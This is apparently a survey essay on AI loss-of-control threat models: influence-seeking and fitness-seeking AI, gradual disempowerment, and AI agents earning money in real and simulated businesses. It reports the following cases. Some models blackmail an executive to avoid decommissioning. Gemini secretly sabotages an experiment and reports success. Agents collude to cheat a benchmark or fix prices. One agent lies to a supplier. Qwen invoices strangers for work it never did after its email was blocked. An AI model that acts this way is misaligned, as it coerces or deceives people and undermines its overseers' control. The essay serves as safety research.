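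Christiano also describes a version with no visible catastrophe. As armies and bureaucracies automate, military leaders might one day give an order and find that nothing happens. They might panic and try to respond, but find that the response depends on the same machinery. To cause this deliberately, the systems would need institutional awareness, meaning knowledge of who carries out orders and who could override them. In a fast takeoff, he expects the same basic problems to arise within an AI laboratory instead of across the world. A good understanding of that laboratory might then give an influence-seeking system most of the awareness it needed at first.

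### Wanting a good score instead of lasting power

Christiano's systems care about the influence they will have after a catastrophe, but many misaligned systems might not look that far ahead. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes fitness-seeking, a family of misaligned motivations centred on performing well in training and evaluation. Current AI systems already show signs of it when they write code that passes only the known tests, or play down problems in their work. Redwood Research contrasts fitness-seekers with "classic schemers", which share one long-term goal that requires control over the whole world's resources.

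Fitness-seekers can want quite different things. An earlier essay, Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), distinguishes a system that wants a high reward on the current episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward, from one that cares only about the return on its current action. In reinforcement learning, the return on an action at time *t* is the sum of the rewards that follow, with later ones counting for less:

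*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ is the discount. When a language model gets a single reward at the end of a task, as is standard, the two motivations lead to the same behaviour. A third kind, the deployment influence-seeker, wants to be the system that does the work after release, even if it has to give up reward now. It is the closest of the three to Christiano's influence-seekers, though it usually looks no further ahead than the deployment.

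| Motivation | What the system wants | What it has to understand | Grade of awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | A high reward on the current episode | How its work will be scored | Local |
| Deployment influence-seeking | To do the work after release | How the developer chooses and withdraws systems | Institutional |
| Long-term scheming | An outcome that requires lasting power | How to gain power and keep it against opposition | Global by the end |

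There is some reason to expect motivations that require less strategic awareness. A schemer performs well only because this serves its long-term goal, so it needs the extra reasoning that it should stop if performing well no longer serves that goal. It might never use that reasoning during training, and Redwood Research suggests that the reasoning could gradually disappear, leaving a system that simply wants to perform well.

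Developers could still accidentally push a system towards the more demanding motivations further down the table. In what Redwood Research calls an honest test, developers truthfully offer a system control over its own reward in an isolated environment. A reward-seeker that believes them should accept, even if it knows they will then try to train away its reward-seeking. A deployment influence-seeker should decline so that developers keep using it. Both systems may have the same knowledge, but only the influence-seeker has a reason to plan with it. If developers keep training until no system accepts the offer, they may end up with influence-seekers, schemers, or reward-seekers that no longer believe such offers. Christiano has a very similar worry about rewarding systems that seem nice.

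Even a system that pursues only a high score could contribute to a loss of human control. It might do good work only where somebody can check it, leaving flaws in AI safety research that nobody notices. This behavior requires only local awareness. Capabilities research is easier to check by experiment, so the damage could be serious if AI capabilities advanced quickly while developers relied on the flawed safety research.

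Such a system might also serve someone else's strategy. Many fitness-seekers want something that is easy to provide, so a person or another AI could offer them reward in return for help against their developers. Only whoever made the offer would have to understand the plan. Alternatively, one running copy might adopt an ambitious goal during deployment and spread it to others through shared memory or messages. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible way for current internal deployments to lead directly to a catastrophic loss of control, though it considers all such ways implausible. The goal might have to arise only once, but the copies that adopted it would still need to know how to achieve it.

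Finally, a very capable fitness-seeker might take control by force because it no longer trusted people to keep rewarding it. It would then need all the strategic awareness that a takeover requires. A takeover is a more realistic way to secure the reward if the system treats a whole deployment as one episode than if it expects its reward after a short task.

Fitness-seekers should also find it harder to act together, because a system that wants its own reward would report another to get it. But this selfishness may not be reliable. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to work in isolation on a benchmark, had cooperated to cheat on it, and that some had risked their own scores to help the group.

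### The blackmail experiment and what followed

The best-known experiment on AI as an untrustworthy insider is Agentic Misalignment, which Anthropic published in 2025. Researchers put models from many developers into fictional dilemmas. In one, the model handled email at a simulated company and learned that the company was about to decommission it and that Kyle, who had authority over the shutdown, was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him unless he cancelled the shutdown.

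According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in up to 96% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, and Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have not blackmailed anyone in this evaluation.

The high rates are weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The emails contained both a threat to the model and information it could use as leverage, and they suggested that a colleague had already tried legitimate persuasion and failed. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team as saying that the exercise was meant to give policymakers "results that are visceral enough to land with people".

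The model may also have been imitating fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think it read the prompt as the opening of a drama and fell back on what it had learned before safety training about how AIs behave in such stories. In a related test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This possibility makes the experiment weaker evidence of a settled desire for influence, though the blackmail would harm a real target either way.

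The blackmail shows local strategic awareness. In an example that Kutasov and colleagues reproduce, the model reasons that decommissioning would end its ability to serve its assigned goal, and that information about the affair could prevent this. To plan the blackmail, the model had to connect Kyle's affair to the decision to decommission it, but it did not need to know how the company as a whole worked. A model that understood the company better might have worried that Kyle would forward the threat to the security team.

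Kutasov and colleagues trace the behaviour mainly to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tool use. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations reduced its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which the AI advised *users* about their ethical dilemmas worked as well as the largest set of staged temptations, with one twenty-eighth of the data. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also substantially reduced agentic misalignment by training models on documents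 about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training.

These results bear on Christiano's doubts about suppression. After Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, the model almost stopped blackmailing people, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, so its good test result partly hid the problem. This doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 was seeking influence, since it might have learned only a narrow lesson. The broader training is more encouraging because it improved behaviour in situations unlike the training examples. Even so, Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot rule out that a model would take catastrophic action in some untested situation.

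Training changed the model's choices more than its understanding. In one example after the advice training, the model still lists blackmail as its first option, followed by telling the leadership about the affair, which might damage Kyle's credibility and cause delays, and raising concerns about the rushed timetable. It notes that the chief executive has already approved the decision and given Kyle full authority, and decides to comply. This response shows more institutional awareness than the blackmail did, to the extent that written reasoning reflects how a model reached its decision.

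An agent can also do harm by siding with its employer. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that most of these experiments test whether an AI will act against a company's legitimate interests. It instead tests cases where the company's interests conflict with the law, and finds a gap in the models' alignment there too. An agent that sides with a corrupt firm might well gain trust inside it, and to do so would only need to know what its managers wanted.

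Newer simulations show models using somewhat broader knowledge of an organisation. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes a simulated AI laboratory where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment. In one run, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job, its colleagues would notice and probably restart it, so it secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. Gemini covertly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did so in a combined 200 runs. In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found evidence that a company founder was misleading investors. It passed the evidence to the lawyer handling the company's closure and, although the founder had told it to stop, later warned investors not to rely on his figures. This required knowing who else had a say in the matter, which is a modest form of institutional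 awareness. The researchers deliberately searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models, so the rates can't be used to rank the models. Gemini also said in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

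## Loss of human control when no AI system seeks power

People could also lose control of their institutions without any AI system trying to take it. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report calls this passive loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to AI and stop overseeing them, either because the decisions are too fast or complicated to check or because people have come to trust the results. The report distinguishes this from active loss of control, in which AI systems themselves undermine human control, for instance by resisting shutdown.

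The purchasing agent could cause a small passive loss of control even if it behaved perfectly, never splitting an order to get under a limit or arguing with an auditor. Suppose the firm lets its human buyers go and the suppliers get used to dealing with software. After a few years, nobody at the firm could buy a tyre without the agent. None of this requires the agent to know what power is. A threat model of this kind therefore needs an explanation, independent of the AI's plans, of why people would give up control and why they couldn't take it back.

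### Goals that are easy to measure

In the first part of *What failure looks like*, Christiano expects machine learning to improve performance both on tasks with easily measured results and on tasks without them, but much faster on the first kind. For example, someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help was good.

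Suppose a police force lets an AI system adjust its patrols and complaint forms, and rewards it for reducing reported crime. The system tries thousands of small changes. Some prevent burglaries, and others make the form so long that fewer victims finish it. Both lower the count, and the longer form costs less. The system needs only the count as feedback, and it doesn't have to represent the victims who gave up. The figures then mislead the public about how much crime there is, even though nobody decided to hide it.

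People would notice the early failures and choose better measures. Christiano expects this to work for a while, until the fixes become too complicated for people to reason about and are themselves found by trial and error towards some measurable goal. By the end of this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", companies profit largely by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, and their advisers manipulate them into believing that they have. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, because people do get richer for a time and any country that slows down falls behind.

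Trial and error is a better explanation for the manipulated customers than for the captured regulators. A company can test a thousand advertisements in an afternoon, but it gets few chances to influence a regulator and may wait years for the result. A system that influenced regulators well would probably need a model of them, which is institutional awareness, unless human lobbyists supplied it. Christiano sees no sharp distinction between a measure that no longer tracks what it was meant to measure and a system that has stopped pursuing that measure.

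### Competition between automated companies

The AI researcher Andrew Critch puts more weight on competition. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a "Production Web" that begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions to its managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies automate. The most automated ones, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another, and eventually they need nothing from companies outside the web.

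People get cheap goods throughout, which makes it hard to prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or only appeasing it. By the time people are sure, they depend too heavily on the web to stop it, and its factories gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate management first, in another they start with engineering, and in a third the banks automate too instead of being bypassed. The outcome is the same in each because competition favours whoever produces faster. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

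The management software has a good deal of information about how its own company distributes money and authority, which is the kind of information institutional awareness covers. But it uses that information to do the job it was bought for. The scenario would unfold the same way if the software had no information about governments or other industries. The companies exclude people from the economy only through their combined effect. Withdrawing the software from one company would not help much, because its competitors would take its customers.

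It is less clear whether the last step can happen without strategic awareness. Critch describes the web's facilities as "well-defended", so somebody must defend them. In the version with automated banks, governments could shut the web down only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them, so humans do some of the defending. In the fastest version, autonomous trading organisations model human institutions, leak damaging information about companies and send armed drones to visit heads of state. Those systems clearly have strategic awareness. All the versions involve the same competitive pressure, but only the slower ones come close to not requiring strategic awareness.

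### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to the economy, the state and culture. It argues that these have served people reasonably well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them could run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

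People do most of the producing and buying in the economy. Wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI does the work, money stops flowing mainly to workers. Firms that involve people in every decision lose business to firms that don't. Workers and employers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement.

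States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. States funded by oil revenue already tend to depend less on their citizens and can act more independently of them. Soldiers and police can refuse an order, or stand aside while others overthrow the government, but an automated force might not do either.

Culture has depended on people to carry it, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems could write, spread and absorb ideas themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, mostly harmless example in "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models, a process that didn't require Sydney to understand what training data was. Models from other companies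 could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

When people lose influence over one of these institutions, they become less able to use it to correct the others. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. If the state also regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI, it gains more say over what voters believe. Rich automated companies can also spend money to influence both politics and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

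The loss could be hard to notice. Suppose the economy grows by 20% a year for twenty years while people's spending grows by 3%. People would then spend about 80% more than they do now, but their spending would fall from 70% of the economy to about 3%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

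Each AI system in this account can do exactly what its users ask. One ranks job applicants, another collects taxes, and a third recommends films, and none has to know that the others exist. The process may not even require autonomous AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If such teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects values their human members don't hold, important work could drift away from human values even while people are still involved in all of it.

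Strategic awareness may be necessary in the most extreme scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an automated state that treats its citizens as threats to manage. The state's AI systems would have to recognise threats, unless human officials still did.

### Gradual and sudden catastrophes

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a related contrast. She calls the usual view the decisive hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI might cause an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. These disruptions include disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses, which people usually treat as social problems rather than existential ones. For example, a society with working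 banks and trusted courts might survive a cyberattack that would cause one without them to collapse.

Humans cause some of these disruptions deliberately, and none of them requires an AI that understands power. But slow catastrophes can still involve AI systems that understand power, such as Christiano's influence-seekers, and sudden ones can happen without them. In Critch's "flash war", two countries each build an AI system that watches the other's weapons and retaliates automatically. One system malfunctions and raises a false alarm, and the resulting war kills everyone, though neither system has to know what a war is. In a second version, human officers launch the weapons after the same false alarm.

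### How much work people already delegate

Some of the most detailed figures on delegation come from AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, tracks how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people oversee it. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but was at least a collaborator in over 90% of it.

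These figures are rough. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude study how they were done, and had separate copies of Claude rate how automated they were. The 26% is therefore Claude's estimate of its own role at a single AI company.

Outside evidence suggests the same. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the speedup coming from AI's help. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in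 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

The oversight figures may matter more for passive loss of control. IT之家 reports that an automated monitor covered more than a billion decisions by Anthropic's agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system marks roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 reach a human reviewer. People can hardly check this much AI work without delegating most of the checking to automated systems.

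People can delegate work to AI without having lost control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it, so dependence or a temporary handover isn't enough. The 26% measures how much work has moved to AI, not how long Anthropic's researchers would need to take it back or what they would lose to competitors in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues suggest broader indicators, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends without supervision.

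### Davidson's objection

In August 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson published *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the most detailed reply to Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that people could lose control without any AI seeking power. But he thinks these paths still rely on misaligned AI, and he worries about them much less than about power-seeking.

Davidson argues that the end of wages doesn't disempower everyone if AI systems do what their owners want. Some people will own capital, AI can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. This would probably leave a small group with extreme power. He can't see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would also lose control, since truthful superintelligent assistants could warn them. He guesses that everyone being disempowered despite solved alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme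 concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

The remaining possibility is that AI systems neglect human interests but don't seek power. Davidson considers this a distinct threat but doubts that it would last. Millions of AI systems could be doing alignment research during the years of drift. If they were reasonably well aligned, they would make their successors better aligned. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage the research, which would make this a power-seeking threat again.

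Kulveit replied in the comments that much depends on what "aligned" means. He thinks gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI does what its developers want and handles conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. A government's AI systems might serve the government as an institution rather than the person nominally in charge. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, for example, but the King has little say in how they are spent. Another commenter objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion and an execution, which looks more like a takeover. The example shows that a ruler can keep a title after losing the power that came with it, but not that this can happen peacefully.

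One of Kulveit's co-authors added that companies might know how to align AI and still not do it, because the safer systems perform worse and competitors won't wait. A leader might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI do as it pleases afterwards.

Davidson's objection to the claim that obedient AI would disempower everyone is strong. But he expects only a small group to keep control, so the objection is much less reassuring for people outside that group.

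### Whether AI advisers would warn people

Understanding more of the world makes an AI more dangerous in a planned takeover, but Davidson's point about advisers suggests that in aligned systems it should lower the risk of gradual disempowerment. An AI purchasing agent that knows only about its suppliers can't warn anyone that people are becoming unnecessary to the economy. An AI adviser could foresee this only if it understood how companies, states and public opinion affect one another.

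The adviser would also have to be candid. Davidson tried to make the best case that AI won't be, imagining customers who prefer flattery, governments that want AI to justify their policies, and companies that stop selling truthful systems because the answers make the companies look bad. He found this case more convincing than he had expected. But AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to questions they can't check.

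People might also ignore a good adviser. One person replied by asking why political leaders so often appoint or listen to bad advisers today. Davidson conceded that warnings might fail if the danger was a future much worse than the one people could have had, rather than everyone's death.

Even leaders who believe the warning may find that acting on it alone costs too much. Suppose two companies each decide every year whether to keep human checks on their AI, with these payoffs for A and B:

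| | B keeps the checks | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops them | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a single year, each company does better by dropping the checks whatever the other does. A truthful adviser would confirm this. Davidson expects cooperation because the same few actors meet repeatedly. If each company keeps its checks until the other drops them, and then drops its own for good, keeping them pays when

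3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

where δ is how much next year counts relative to this one. The condition holds when δ is at least 0.5. Advisers could help by making each company aware of later years and by detecting cheating. They would help less if one year without checks gave a company a permanent lead, since the later rounds would then no longer be between equals. The companies might also disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating.

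Keeping AI systems ignorant of world affairs so that they can't plan a takeover would also prevent them from warning people about a slow loss of control. Developers could reserve broad knowledge for systems that only give advice, but an adviser that leaders trusted would have influence of its own.

### How far this is a threat from misaligned AI

Christiano's scenario fits the usual definition of misalignment, because the police force wanted less crime and its system learned to discourage complaints. The Production Web fits that definition in part. Its software gives companies what they want for years, but its real objectives came from training and are opaque, and it keeps pursuing them after people stop benefiting.

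Gradual disempowerment fits the category of misaligned-AI threat models least well. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) interprets their argument as requiring no single misaligned act. It treats drift across society and optimisation by a single agent as independent routes to the same outcome, in which people keep formal authority that has no force. In the pure form of the scenario, the misalignment is between people and their institutions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that Kulveit and colleagues don't explicitly present their scenario as AI loss of control, although it describes something similar.

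Only some versions of passive loss of control are misaligned-AI threat models. Misalignment can start the process or make it worse, but competition between people whose AI systems do what they ask might be enough to start it. In the purest versions, human institutions cause most of the loss of control, so these versions don't show that misaligned AI can disempower humanity without understanding anything.

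The two dangers still add to each other. A commenter on Davidson's essay pointed out that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if the economy still needed people. Very bad governments have mostly refrained from starving or killing a large fraction of their citizens, plausibly because they needed them. If AI had already replaced the workers who could strike and the soldiers who could refuse orders, a misaligned system would face less resistance and so need less strategic awareness.

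## Accumulating money and resources through ordinary commerce

A misaligned AI system might also earn resources by selling things people want. It could build up money this way without breaking into anything, and its customers and suppliers would welcome the business. The danger would come later, when it spent the money on its own aims. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, this worry is one reason Andon Labs, a startup, lets AI agents run real shops to see what they do. Petersson (2025) similarly notes in *Vending-Bench* that many hypothetical scenarios of dangerous AI require a system that can acquire capital.

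The threat model has five steps:

1. The system gets access to accounts and markets.
2. It sells something at a profit.
3. It keeps control of the earnings.
4. It reinvests them.
5. It turns its wealth into power over people or institutions.

Selling plausibly requires only local strategic awareness. Keeping the earnings may require institutional awareness, because owners, banks and courts can take money back. Turning wealth into lasting power may require even broader awareness.

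We can test this guess with the example of the purchasing agent. Suppose the logistics firm lets the agent sell surplus tyres and pallets online and spend the proceeds as it chooses. The firm opens the bank account and registers with the marketplace, so the agent needs no strategic awareness for the first step.

### Profit without understanding

A program can make money without any idea of what money is. The economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which simple learning programs set prices for competing products in a simulated market. In the basic version, two sellers could each choose among 15 prices, and each program remembered only what both had charged in the previous round. For every such pair of prices *s*, and every price *p* it could charge next, a program kept an estimate *Q* of its long-run profit.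 After each round it corrected the estimate it had just used:

*Q*(*s*, *p*) ← (1 − α) · *Q*(*s*, *p*) + α · [π + δ · max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)]

Here π is the profit from that round, and *s*′ is the new pair of prices. The maximum is over the prices *p*′ that the program could charge next. α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much later profit counts. Each program stored everything it learned in a table of 3,375 numbers.

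The programs began by trying prices at random and ended up charging well above competitive prices. Their profits typically rose 70 to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the economists forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. The programs never communicated, and nobody had told them to collude. Nothing in the table represented a rival company or what more money could buy, so these programs fail Carlsmith's check as clearly as AlphaGo does.

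But trial and error was slow. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, and 500,000 rounds at one price change a day would take almost 1,400 years. They also had a fixed product and a steady supply of simulated customers, and they could not go bankrupt.

Language models need much less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer gave GPT-4 a similar pricing task in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), and its agents reached above-competitive prices within a few hundred rounds. Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. Worry about starting a price war seems to have contributed to the high prices, which suggests the agents had at least some local awareness that a rival would respond.

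More recent models sometimes collude openly. In Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs simulation, several AI agents run competing vending machines at one location and may trade or cooperate. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Its successor, Opus 5.5, could also see what a cartel would gain it and considered collusion about thirty times, but never took part.

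A lack of strategic awareness may even help a program keep what it earns. Competition law mostly targets agreements, and an email proposing a cartel is good evidence of one. If two programs' prices drift upwards separately, there is no agreement for a court to find.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

A new business has to find a product and customers, which a pricing program already has. The most direct test of whether AI can do this is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), released in December 2026. Three frontier models each thought up and ran five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business and 77 hours to make a profit.

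In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and the models could start other agents to help them. Under the rules, the models could not approach strangers to make sales. They had to give refunds readily, deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

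All 15 businesses lost money. The losses came to $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models.

| Model | Developer | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 1 | $256 |

All three models would have done better to leave all their money in the bank. Astra came first because it did little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned customers away because it read the delivery rule too strictly.

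Claude mainly sold permit reports for builders and same-day funeral programmes. It took in $698 but spent heavily on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. At 4%, with the same prices and no extra costs, Claude would have earned about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710, and almost broken even. That fits Andon Labs' conclusion, reported by Faisal, that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

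A 77-hour run shows very little about what these models could do with more time. Three days is too short for a new shop to win repeat customers or learn which advertisements work, and many sound businesses lose money for months. The sample is also tiny, and the funeral programmes alone account for about half of Claude's losses. The businesses opened on 30 November, so holiday shopping probably affected demand.

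### A vending machine, a shop and a café

AI agents have done much better in a longer simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year. The model has to pay $2 a day for the location, negotiate by email, and find suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. In mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a final balance of $16,484, followed by GPT-6 Astra with $15,515, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628.

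These balances leave out the cost of running the models. Running Astra for a simulated year costs $810, more than the starting capital. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, gets 93% of Astra's score for $104.

Some models get good prices by predicting what a supplier will believe. In one run that Andon Labs describes, Opus 5.5 had just paid $1.35 per soda. It told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. The model had to understand how one salesperson would react to a rival's offer, but it did not need to know anything about the wider market.

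Andon Labs also runs a real vending machine in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reports that its first AI shopkeeper lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees goad it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that humans probably couldn't do much better than the current AI shopkeeper. He has an interest in saying so, and an office machine has a steady supply of customers, but the improvement seems real.

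Running a physical shop is harder. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, $100,000 to open a shop and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shop, Andon Market, had made sales but no profit by August. A month later its balance was down to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a reporter's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

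The Andon Café in Stockholm took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,700) in its first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Its agent, Mona, sold one customer 300 coffee vouchers for $952 and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. But the café lost $6,000 under Gemini before GPT took over, according to ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*. In September, technews reported that the café and the shop were both still losing money, partly because of rent and wages.

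### Why the businesses lost money

The shop's biggest problem seems to be that few people want what it sells. The reporter found board games, random paperbacks and fancy soap dispensers, and no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. In MMM-Bench, marketing was a problem too, since every sale came through paid advertisements and few of the people who clicked on them bought anything.

Memory was another weakness. Luna wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours. More storage might not be enough to fix this, because when Petersson tested earlier models, their breakdowns did not clearly coincide with their working memory filling up.

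Some mistakes were simply poor judgement, such as Mona's order of 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. A human shopkeeper might also have struggled to pay the rent, and nobody ran the same shop without AI for comparison.

Lack of strategic awareness seems to have played only a small part. After 13 days, the shop agent wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that novelty won't sustain a three-year lease, and that the business will fail fast unless it gets the stock, prices and supplier relationships right. The agent could describe what the business needed to survive, but it still filled the shelves with things few people wanted.

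*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) also describes Claude Fable 5.2 as one of Anthropic's most situationally aware recent models. That awareness may have cost it money in Vending-Bench 2. Fable realised that it was in a test and remembered the paper about it. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap. It placed only small orders, which ruled out wholesale prices, and bargained so weakly that it paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score.

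Anthropic's first shopkeeper may be the clearest case of missing awareness, because it did not seem to foresee that people would exploit its generosity. But it might have been generous because it cared more about pleasing customers than about profit. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that agents regularly showed this preference, and an agent could act on it while knowing what it would cost.

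### Who controls the earnings

Even if the models get over these problems and the purchasing agent makes a steady profit on pallets, the money still belongs to the firm. D'Souza (2026), in *Principals*, recounts how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a grieving customer a discount. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, but a tribunal made it pay. If a company is responsible for its AI's promises, it presumably also owns what the AI earns.

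An agent that knows nothing about owners, banks or courts can still keep its earnings while the firm is satisfied, because the finance director leaves the money in its budget as long as it brings a good return. The agent needs institutional awareness to keep the money when somebody wants it back. If it doesn't know who can freeze the account, it can't prepare for that, for instance by committing the money to long contracts or persuading the director to defend its budget.

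A trial by another company shows how quickly outsiders can react. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours, and were told to make as much money as possible. Qwen 3.8 sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it began to bill strangers through the payment company Stripe, for a total of $12,431, for work they had not ordered and it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices, and none of the seven models earned anything. Finding a way around the block took some local knowledge, but the invoices were a poor way to get money Qwen could keep, because anyone who paid could have demanded a refund.

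Opening accounts poses a similar problem. In MMM-Bench, Gemini 4 Neon twice made up a birth date to get through a sign-up form. Claude refused to make one up, and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. A false birth date may be enough to open an account, but it gives the provider a reason to close the account later.

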